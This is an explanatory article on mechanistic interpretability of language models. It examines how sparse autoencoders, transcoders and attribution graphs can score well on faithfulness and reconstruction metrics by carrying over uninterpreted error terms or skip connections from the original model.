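# Interpretability methods that score well by reproducing the original opaque computation

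## What does it mean for an explanation to copy what it should explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of the work concerns large language models, which take a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A common method is to replace part of the model with something a person can read and then check that the model still behaves as before. However, the replacement may pass this check because it has carried over a piece of the original that nobody understands. Such a piece is an opaque part, meaning any component of an explanation that comes from the model, or that training has fitted to the model, and that nobody has interpreted.

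This problem predates current methods. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, distinguished an explanation's interpretability, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow, from its completeness, meaning that it accurately describes how the system operates. A perfectly complete explanation of a neural network is always available, they noted, because one can list every operation and parameter. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly argued that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model. A list of parameters obviously doesn't provide understanding, but copying is easy to miss when the copied piece is part of a mostly readable explanation and the readable part gets the credit for matching the model.

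### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector of d numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model), and it updates that vector layer by layer. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. The whole running sequence of updates is the residual stream, and every component adds its output to what the stream already holds. Simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one layer takes two steps:

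x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

An attention head moves information between positions. For the token at position t, it computes a weight a(t, s) for each position s up to and including t, and outputs the sum of a(t, s)·Wxₛ over those positions, where W is a fixed matrix. The set of weights is called the attention pattern. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(x) = Bσ(Ax). The intermediate numbers are the neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for other units.

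The units they settled on are features. A feature has a direction in activation space and a strength, and ideally it stands for one concept. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that has to rebuild an activation from a few active features. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline,

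z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z lists the strengths of the features, the columns of D are their directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and feature activity. A variant called TopK drops the penalty on activity and keeps only the k largest entries of z. The error term, x − x̂, is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) named this unexplained variance "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

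An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder describes what an MLP layer does. The transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE, TC(x) = Dz + b with z = ReLU(Ex + c), but it is trained to match the layer's output by minimising ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.

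Researchers usually test a trained stand-in by running the original model on a large body of text and recording how well it predicts, then swapping in the stand-in and comparing the results on the same text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. The replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of a set of test prompts.

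### How researchers score the match

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares vectors:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. Zero means an exact reconstruction, and 1 means the stand-in does no better than always answering with the mean. Papers often quote 1 − FVU as "variance explained". Directions with large variance dominate the number. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the model Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction held about 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total and still left 33% of the variance outside that one direction unexplained.

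A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) also does not establish that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of three SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each design explained about 67% of the variance, but one recovered only 3 of the features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares a trained SAE with an ideal one that holds exactly the true features of a toy model. When the limit on active features was lower than the true number, the trained SAE achieved better reconstruction than the ideal one by blending correlated features.

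L0 measures sparsity as the average number of features active per token, and a lower L0 usually makes an SAE's output easier to interpret. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, recommends comparing SAEs at an L0 between 20 and 200.

Two further scores look at the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers report how much it rises after the swap. A common rescaled form is

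loss recovered = (H′ − H₀) / (H − H₀)

with H the original loss, H′ the loss after the swap, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model, so almost anything looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this scale. Yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

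The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), compares the original model's full distribution P over next tokens with the altered model's distribution Q, so it detects changes in predictions that cancel out in the average loss. KL divergence and FVU can rank methods differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. Adding further terms, including a direct connection from the layer's input, improved FVU but did not change KL. Some of what a stand-in reconstructs apparently doesn't affect the model's predictions.

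Circuit faithfulness applies to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that someone proposes as responsible for a task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replace every component outside the circuit C with its average value, measure performance m on the task, and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

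The automated interpretability score is the only one of the six that concerns meaning. In SAEBench, a language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses that description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. The score is repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on one SAE. However, the score does not measure how much of the explanation can be interpreted. The test draws features at random, so a feature that supplies half the reconstruction counts the same as one that supplies almost none, and the test omits any part of the explanation that is not a feature.

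None of these scores penalizes an explanation for containing uninterpreted material. FVU, cross-entropy and KL compare the replacement's results with the original's, not how each computed them. L0 counts only features, so it leaves out error terms and direct connections. Circuit faithfulness includes the contribution of everything in the circuit, whether or not it is interpretable.

### Three explanations that explain nothing

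Some extreme constructions make the gap plain. Take an activation with three coordinates, x = (3, −2, 0.5).

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which we will call the empty autoencoder, has no active features and no bias. For the activation x = (3, −2, 0.5), its reconstruction is x̂ = (0, 0, 0), so its error term x − x̂ is (3, −2, 0.5). Many analyses add the error term back to the reconstruction to keep the model running normally. Here, the sum is exactly x.

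A dictionary with two features per coordinate, one pointing along the positive axis and one along the negative, can rebuild every activation perfectly, because any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For the vector above, "positive axis 1" has strength 3, "negative axis 2" has strength 2 and "positive axis 3" has strength 0.5. This dictionary has the form of an SAE, with an encoder and a decoder, but it only renames the entries of the vector.

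Finally, an SAE can have a skip connection, which carries the input around the features to the output, so that x̂ = Dz + Sx. If S is the identity matrix and every feature is inactive, then x̂ = x for every activation.

| Score | Empty autoencoder plus error term | Coordinate dictionary | Identity skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU, error term included | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FVU of x̂ alone | 1 or more | 0 | 0 |
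| L0 | 0 | about d | 0 |
| Rise in loss, and KL, with everything in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit faithfulness with everything in the circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated interpretability | no active features to grade | probably low | no active features to grade |

The empty autoencoder scores perfectly on every metric once the error term is added back, so its failure is visible only in measurements taken before then. In those measurements, FVU is at least 1, and loss recovered is 0 because the loss is the same as if zeros had replaced the activation.

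The coordinate dictionary can be detected by its L0, which in GPT-2 small would be about 768 active features per token, far above the range that SAEBench recommends. Gao and colleagues note more generally that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches d. The dictionary would probably also score poorly on interpretability, since Marks and colleagues' human raters found individual coordinates much harder to interpret than SAE features. That evidence is less dependable than the L0 count, because Gao and colleagues found that features that fire on a large share of tokens can be trivial to explain under their measure of precision and recall.

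L0 also fails at the other extreme, where an unlimited dictionary has one feature for every possible activation. Only one feature is active at a time, so L0 is 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. Such an autoencoder is just a lookup table. Gao and colleagues describe it as "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and Karvonen and colleagues give the same example. To catch it, a score would have to penalize the size of the dictionary, as scores based on description length do.

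The identity skip connection is the hardest case to detect because none of the standard metrics reveals it. The copied vector is part of x̂, so measuring before any correction makes no difference, and L0 is zero because no features are active. Detecting the copying requires looking at the architecture, or removing the connection and measuring again. No one would publish the pure case, but researchers do train transcoders with a linear skip connection alongside the features, and there the same scores cannot separate the features' contribution from the connection's.

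### The opposite failure

An explanation can also be readable but false. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simple rule based on race might reproduce most of the model's predictions while describing a calculation the model never performs.

Transcoders can also fail in this way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. When the training data repeated one point, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature that fired on that point and output all three ones together. The output was correct and the sparsity was good, but the original layer has no such mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented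 at ICML in 2026, describes a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic, where cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same result.

Copying and false mechanisms call for different tests. An analyst can expose a false mechanism by changing something and checking whether the original and its replacement respond alike. If the analyst nudges one coordinate of Olah's repeated point, the true layer changes one output, while the memorised feature changes three. Researchers call agreement under such changes mechanistic faithfulness. The identity skip connection passes every such test because, like the original, it outputs whatever it receives. An error term passes if the analyst recomputes it after each change, and fails if the analyst keeps its old value.

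*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model primarily explains the replacement, and holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful. Copying creates the opposite problem. The replacement agrees with the original because it contains part of the original, so the agreement is no evidence about the readable part. An explanation can have both problems. Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make their replacement model match the original exactly on a given prompt, and they warn that the match does not guarantee the same mechanisms.

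### Why keep an opaque part at all?

Analysts have good reasons to keep an SAE's errors, the parts of the activations it fails to reconstruct. Without them, the later layers receive activations unlike any they normally get, so the analyst may be studying a damaged model. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small model, the errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Keeping the errors also lets the analyst measure what each feature does while everything else stays the same.

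Setting a component aside can even improve the features that remain. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied comes from a few extremely large activation values, and SAEs trained from different random starting points reconstructed it from different features. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in one training run had no counterpart in another. Delisle and Tan then removed the direction before training and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The removed direction bypasses the features, much as the identity skip connection does for the whole input. This doesn't obscure how much the features explain, because Delisle and Tan state what bypasses them and report a separate FVU for everything else.

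The same opaque vector can be a labelled remainder or a hidden one, depending on how it is reported. An analyst who reports that the empty autoencoder has an FVU of 1, with all of x in the error term, has accurately described a failed explanation. If the analyst reports only that reconstruction plus error matches x perfectly, the remainder is hidden, and readers will wrongly attribute the match to the features. Mentioning the remainder in the methods section isn't enough, because readers also need its size and a score computed without it.

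Gao and colleagues tried a strict version of such a score, which measures how much performance a model would lose if it could use only the parts that people can interpret. They wrote simple text patterns to describe each feature in GPT-2 small, used the patterns to predict the features' strengths, and ran the model on the predicted values. The patterns accounted for more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens alone would. Marks and colleagues took the more common approach, keeping the error terms in their circuits and plotting faithfulness with and without them.

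## What do error terms do in circuits built from sparse autoencoders?

Marks and colleagues scored sparse feature circuits with and without error terms. A sparse feature circuit is a graph that shows which SAE features a language model relies on for a particular task and how those features influence one another. Marks and colleagues first posted the method in 2024 with results for Pythia-70M, and published a version in 2025 that added Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google.

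### How to build a sparse feature circuit

The method attaches SAEs to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer, and writes each activation as an exact sum:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the error term. The analyst can treat every zᵢ and every ε, at every token position, as a node in a graph. A feature node holds one number, while an error node holds a vector of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M.

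The next step is to estimate how much each node matters. Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt), and a number m that measures the model's preference between two answers, here log P(are) − log P(is). The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the model runs on the clean prompt but a takes the value it has on the patch prompt:

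IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)

An exact calculation needs a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient ∇ₐm, the rate at which m changes as a changes on the clean prompt:

ÎE(a) = ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

If a feature has strength 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the patch prompt, and m rises by 0.2 per unit of strength, the estimated change in m is 0.4. For an error node, the same formula takes the dot product of two vectors, so features and errors get scores on the same scale.

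The estimate treats the model as linear, which can make it very inaccurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and the exact effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten points between a_clean and a_patch. They then dropped every node whose estimated effect was smaller in absolute value than a chosen threshold, and pruned the connections between nodes in a similar way.

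Marks and colleagues hold the error term ε constant when they compute the features' gradients. If ε were instead recomputed as x − x̂, any change a feature made to x̂ would change ε by the opposite amount. The sum x̂ + ε would stay at x, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

### Circuits with and without their errors

The main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Marks and colleagues used four sentence types and measured each circuit's faithfulness on prompts they had not used to find it. They excluded the first third of each circuit from the test because early nodes respond to particular words.

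With error nodes included, 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons, which have no error terms, needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of Pythia's performance and 50,000 for half of Gemma's. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since an error node holds much more information than a neuron. They plotted two more curves for each model, one without any error nodes and one without those on attention and MLP outputs. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing the residual-stream ones as well severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that a circuit of any size could reach. The paper plots these results without giving exact scores.

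It does give exact figures for the Pythia-70M SAEs, and they support the same conclusion. The table shows the range across six layers when one reconstruction at a time replaces the true activation.

| Activation replaced | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Rise in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 93–99% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 88–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
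| Residual stream | 85–96% | 92–97% | 0.24–0.58 |

The percentages are nearly the same for the three kinds of SAE, but the residual-stream SAEs raise the loss far more. An attention or MLP output is only one addition to the residual stream, so replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction leaves what was already in the stream unchanged. A residual-stream activation holds everything that later layers receive from that position, so those layers lose whatever the SAE drops unless an error node adds it back.

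However, the errors alone are not enough for the model to perform the task. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating a few nodes from a circuit while leaving every error in place. The model apparently needs both the features and the residual-stream errors.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand are much less complete than the best scores suggest. To keep the labelling manageable, they cut the circuit for agreement across a relative clause to 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21. The resulting diagrams describe a sensible procedure in which the model detects the subject's number, finds where the clause begins and ends, and promotes the matching verb. Some nodes in these diagrams are error nodes, which Marks and colleagues could not interpret, so they labelled them by their position or by the group of features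 around them. These labels are guesses about what the error nodes do, and readers could easily mistake them for findings.

### Worse dictionaries can look better

Error nodes also distort comparisons between SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE reconstructs less of its input, so its error node carries more information. That node still counts as one component, so a circuit built on the worse SAE may need fewer components to reach the same faithfulness. With an empty autoencoder, a circuit of error nodes alone reproduces the entire model. One remedy is to report how much of the total effect passes through error nodes. Marks and colleagues noticed in their 2024 version that this share was generally smaller for better SAEs, and suggested that their method could be used to measure SAE quality.

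*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits with no error nodes. Its method places only four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, so fewer errors accumulate, and it trains a mask to choose which features to keep. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. But the model's original layers still do all the computing between SAEs, so the opaque part is now in those layers instead of in error nodes. The circuit identifies the information the model needs at four points, but not how the model computes it.

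Circuits can also be built from neurons, which leave no error because they are already part of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. It used the neurons inside each MLP instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier work had used, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. The SAE circuits in its comparison could still include error nodes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement in Pythia-1b. These results weaken the case for accepting error nodes to keep a circuit small, at least on this task, although a small set of neurons isn't necessarily readable.

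### Removing the errors from Gemma 2 2B

Few researchers have asked what the error nodes in a particular circuit do. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, started from the Gemma diagram for agreement across a relative clause, in prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate". At the last word of the clause, they noticed a long run of residual-stream error nodes, strongly connected to one another, leading up to a "plural subject" feature at layer 18 (of 26, numbered from 0).

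Kutsyk and colleagues first found a problem with the faithfulness score, which they had calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. On prompts where the model gave the two verbs nearly equal probability, the score's denominator, m(M) − m(∅), was close to zero. For example, if the full model's m(M) is 0.6, the empty circuit's m(∅) is 0.5 and the circuit's m(C) is 1.0, faithfulness is 0.5/0.1, or 5. They therefore kept only the prompts on which m(M) was above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. The score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

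Kutsyk and colleagues do not claim that the original results have the same fault. Marks and colleagues' formula averages m over all prompts before dividing, so it should be less sensitive to small denominators. Still, any average can hide a split like this one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives another example, a circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives an object. The circuit agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts that the model got right, but reproduced only 9.3% of its mistakes.

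On the filtered prompts, Kutsyk and colleagues replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their average values in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated and restored selected features to their normal values. They had to restore about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to bring faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 contributed little. If the errors mattered only because they helped to compute the "plural subject" feature, restoring that one feature should have been enough.

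The recovery suggests that most of the damage passes through a small set of features at layers 18 and 19. It is weaker evidence about what the errors contain, because some of the restored features presumably carry information to later layers about whether the subject is plural. Restoring them would then supply part of the answer regardless of what went wrong earlier.

Kutsyk and colleagues also ablated errors in groups of neighbouring layers. Ablating small groups had a mild effect, and before layer 10 faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Ablating groups of eight layers did much more harm, and faithfulness fell to about 0.3 in the worst case, layers 11 to 18. Ablating features across eight layers did less harm than ablating errors, even when the features had a larger total attribution score. They treat these comparisons as rough, partly because models can compensate for damage. Rushing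 and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when they ablated an attention head, later components made up for some of the loss, by amounts that varied widely between prompts. If the same happens with errors, those in small groups of layers may matter more than the faithfulness scores indicate.

### What might the errors contain?

Kutsyk and colleagues favor cross-layer superposition as the explanation. Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers at Anthropic extended this idea across layers, proposing that several layers may each compute part of one feature. An SAE trained on a single layer might learn the finished feature and miss the partial versions, which would end up in the errors. This would explain the connected run of error nodes before layer 18 and why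 the damage grows as errors are removed from more layers. But a signal that the model copies from layer to layer would produce much the same pattern. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why restoring the features did not produce a full recovery, or why the error node at layer 24, unlike the others, works against the correct verb.

A direct test would use a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several layers at once, which should be able to find a feature whose parts lie in different layers. Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train one, but many of its features never became active and its reconstruction was not good enough.

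A simpler possibility is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. This fits Marks and colleagues' observation that better SAEs leave less of the effect in error nodes. It also explains the incomplete recovery, since missing features could influence the output by routes that bypass layers 18 and 19. Kutsyk and colleagues doubt it because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss the same features, even though verb agreement is so common. A commenter on their post suggested that this could happen if the information has a small magnitude and is spread over several dimensions. Learning it would then use up several features and barely improve the reconstruction, so training would tend to make every SAE leave it out. Engels and colleagues could predict part of one layer's error from the SAE outputs of earlier layers, which is compatible with both explanations.

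Kutsyk and colleagues also considered whether the errors hold older, redundant mechanisms left over from training, but thought that ablating the errors did too much damage for this to be true.

The same commenter also suggested that the error nodes may carry no information about the subject and may just keep the activations close to what later layers normally receive. If so, without them the layers that compute the "plural subject" feature would get unfamiliar inputs and fail. This could be true if agreement depends only on the part of the error that is not a linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues had found that this part is about half of the error, and suspected that it comes from the SAE and contains few real features. SAE reconstructions do seem unusually disruptive. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (wesg, 2024) compared them with random vectors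 at the same distance from the true activation, and found that the reconstructions raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much.

Kutsyk replied that this was plausible but didn't explain one result. Replacing the error from a prompt with a singular subject with the error from its plural counterpart, or the reverse, makes the other verb more likely, so the error must differ between singular and plural subjects in a way that later layers use. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, though both effects could be present. But this result doesn't show that the SAEs missed a feature. If an SAE had learned a "plural" feature but slightly underestimated its strength, the remainder would be left in the error, and moving it between prompts would also favour the other verb.

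A variant of the restoration experiment limits how much of the damage unfamiliar inputs can explain. Kutsyk and colleagues set the errors to zero, leaving only the SAE reconstructions, and found that restoring 100 features at layers 16 to 19 raised faithfulness to 1.0. The layers after 19 could evidently use those reconstructions once they had the right features, so any failure caused by unfamiliar inputs must occur earlier. To separate that failure from missing information, the commenter proposed repeating the experiment and ablating the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. Kutsyk said he would be excited to try to rule out the unfamiliar-input explanation experimentally, but had not yet done so.

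## Why does an attribution graph match its model exactly?

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another, and finally the output, while a model processes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built the widely used version from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) instead of the sparse autoencoders in Marks and colleagues' circuits. Transcoders let an analyst trace influence from one feature to the next without going through the MLP's neurons. The graph describes a modified copy of the model, called the local replacement model, whose output on the chosen prompt is identical to the original's. The outputs match because the copy reuses values from the original's run, including everything the CLT failed to predict.

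### How to build a local replacement model

The analyst runs the original model on the prompt and saves its intermediate values. The analyst then replaces the MLP's output y with the CLT's output ŷ at each layer and token position. Because ŷ is approximate, the analyst adds back the error y − ŷ, which brings the total to exactly y. If one coordinate of the MLP's output is 2.0 and the CLT predicts 1.4, the error is 0.6. The error stays at 0.6 even if the analyst later changes a feature. The small research model in the paper has MLPs in 17 of its 18 layers, so a ten-token prompt needs 170 error vectors.

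The attention patterns also come from the original run. The model normally calculates each attention weight a(t, s) from its activations, but the local replacement model reuses the saved weights. For a ten-token prompt, there are 55 of these per head.

The remaining change is to normalisation. A transformer typically rescales the activation before each attention layer and each MLP by dividing it by a measure of its size. The local replacement model divides by the saved number instead of calculating a new one.

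Freezing the attention weights and the divisors makes the interactions between features linear. The input to a feature, meaning the number that goes into its nonlinear function, becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A source feature s contributes to a target t the amount

A(s→t) = zₛ · w(s→t)

where zₛ is the strength of the source and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A feature with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. In the original model the contributions wouldn't add up so neatly, because doubling a feature could also change where the heads attend and how much the normalisation shrinks everything else.

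These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the most likely output tokens, the error terms and the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst tracing a path backward has to stop at the first error node. In Marks and colleagues' circuits, the analyst could follow a chain from one error node to the next.

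### Any transcoder would give the same match

The original and the local replacement model begin with the same embeddings. If they have the same residual stream on entering a layer, the saved weights and divisors give the same attention output, and the CLT's output plus the error gives the same MLP output. The two models therefore leave the layer with the same residual stream. Repeating this argument up to the last layer shows that they make exactly the same predictions.

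This argument does not depend on the quality of the CLT. A CLT with random weights would match the model perfectly, and so would one with no active features, whose error terms would be the full MLP outputs, as with the empty autoencoder earlier. In every case the original MLP outputs pass through unchanged, which is how Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the local replacement model. The exact match is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the model. Without error terms or saved values, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT reached only the 50% agreement mentioned earlier.

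*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to an image-generating model and adds a saved correction for the tiny rounding differences that arise when a computer recalculates the attention output. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons and leaves the forward pass, the calculation that produces the output, unchanged. Its replacement model differs from the original only in how it computes gradients, so the outputs have to agree.

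The match also holds for only one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the error terms are specific to the input. For a new prompt, the analyst has to run the original model again to get new errors, attention patterns and divisors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They suspect that the frozen divisors are one reason their local model gives the wrong size for effects when they perturb it.

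As with SAE errors, adding the error terms back helps the analysis, because each feature then has the strength that the CLT computes from the model's real activations. But the analyst needs a separate measure of how much of the graph is readable.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each node's incoming shares sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If A is the matrix of shares, the total influence between every pair of nodes, over paths of all lengths, is

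B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

A small graph shows the difference. It has one input, two features (F1 and F2) and some error nodes.

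| Node | Sources of its input | Share not from errors | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | F1 0.5, F2 0.3, error 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| F1 | input 0.6, error 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| F2 | input 0.5, error 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Two paths lead from the input to the output, so

replacement = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45

Averaged over the three nodes that receive input,

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.69

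Features supply 80% of the output's direct input, but more than half of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Someone who looked only at these direct inputs would greatly overestimate how much the graph explains.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate what the scores mean by comparing two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". One graph uses the CLT and the other uses per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer.

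| Graph for the "telephone" prompt | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures are not averages, but the paper also plots averages over 260 prompts, and the move from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brings the biggest improvement there too.

The completeness scores are almost equal but the replacement scores are far apart, probably because losses multiply along a path. On another prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence with the CLT and 78% with per-layer transcoders, paths of these lengths keep about 60% and 40%. This rough calculation combines two prompts and treats every step alike, but the results are close to the real scores. Much of the CLT's advantage seems to come from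 shorter paths, which are an improvement only if the original model also skips those steps.

The replacement score measures something that can't be seen in the output. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, several organisations reproduced the method on open models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the model predict text more accurately without error terms. The KL divergence from the original fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders had become better at imitating the model's predictions without reducing the role of the error nodes.

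### The diagrams people read explain less

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges, so analysts prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues count the pruned nodes as errors when they score a graph. In the replications, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position. Counting removed features as error is fair because a feature that nobody looks at doesn't explain anything, and it shows how much completeness is lost by simplifying the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt, its completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (their default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

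The diagrams in the paper are simpler still. Analysts choose the features that seem most interesting and group those with related meanings. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams because they often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give scores for one such diagram, in which a person sorted 21 features into five groups to explain how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its completeness was 0.70 and its replacement score was 0.30, so about 70% of the influence came from errors or from features outside the diagram. An automatic method that grouped 458 features scored 0.83 and 0.53. The features in the smaller diagram do matter, since amplifying them could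 change the model's answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states. But the familiar explanation, that Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin, accounts for a minority of what the graph contains.

### When the trail ends in an error node

In some graphs, error nodes hide the part of the computation the analyst wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a misspelled, randomly capitalised prompt that asks for an office macro to find and extract passwords. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active where its answer begins. But almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the analyst can't trace where the refusal came from. The graph is consistent with the model having decoded the request and recognised it as harmful, but also with it having just reacted to the strange spelling.

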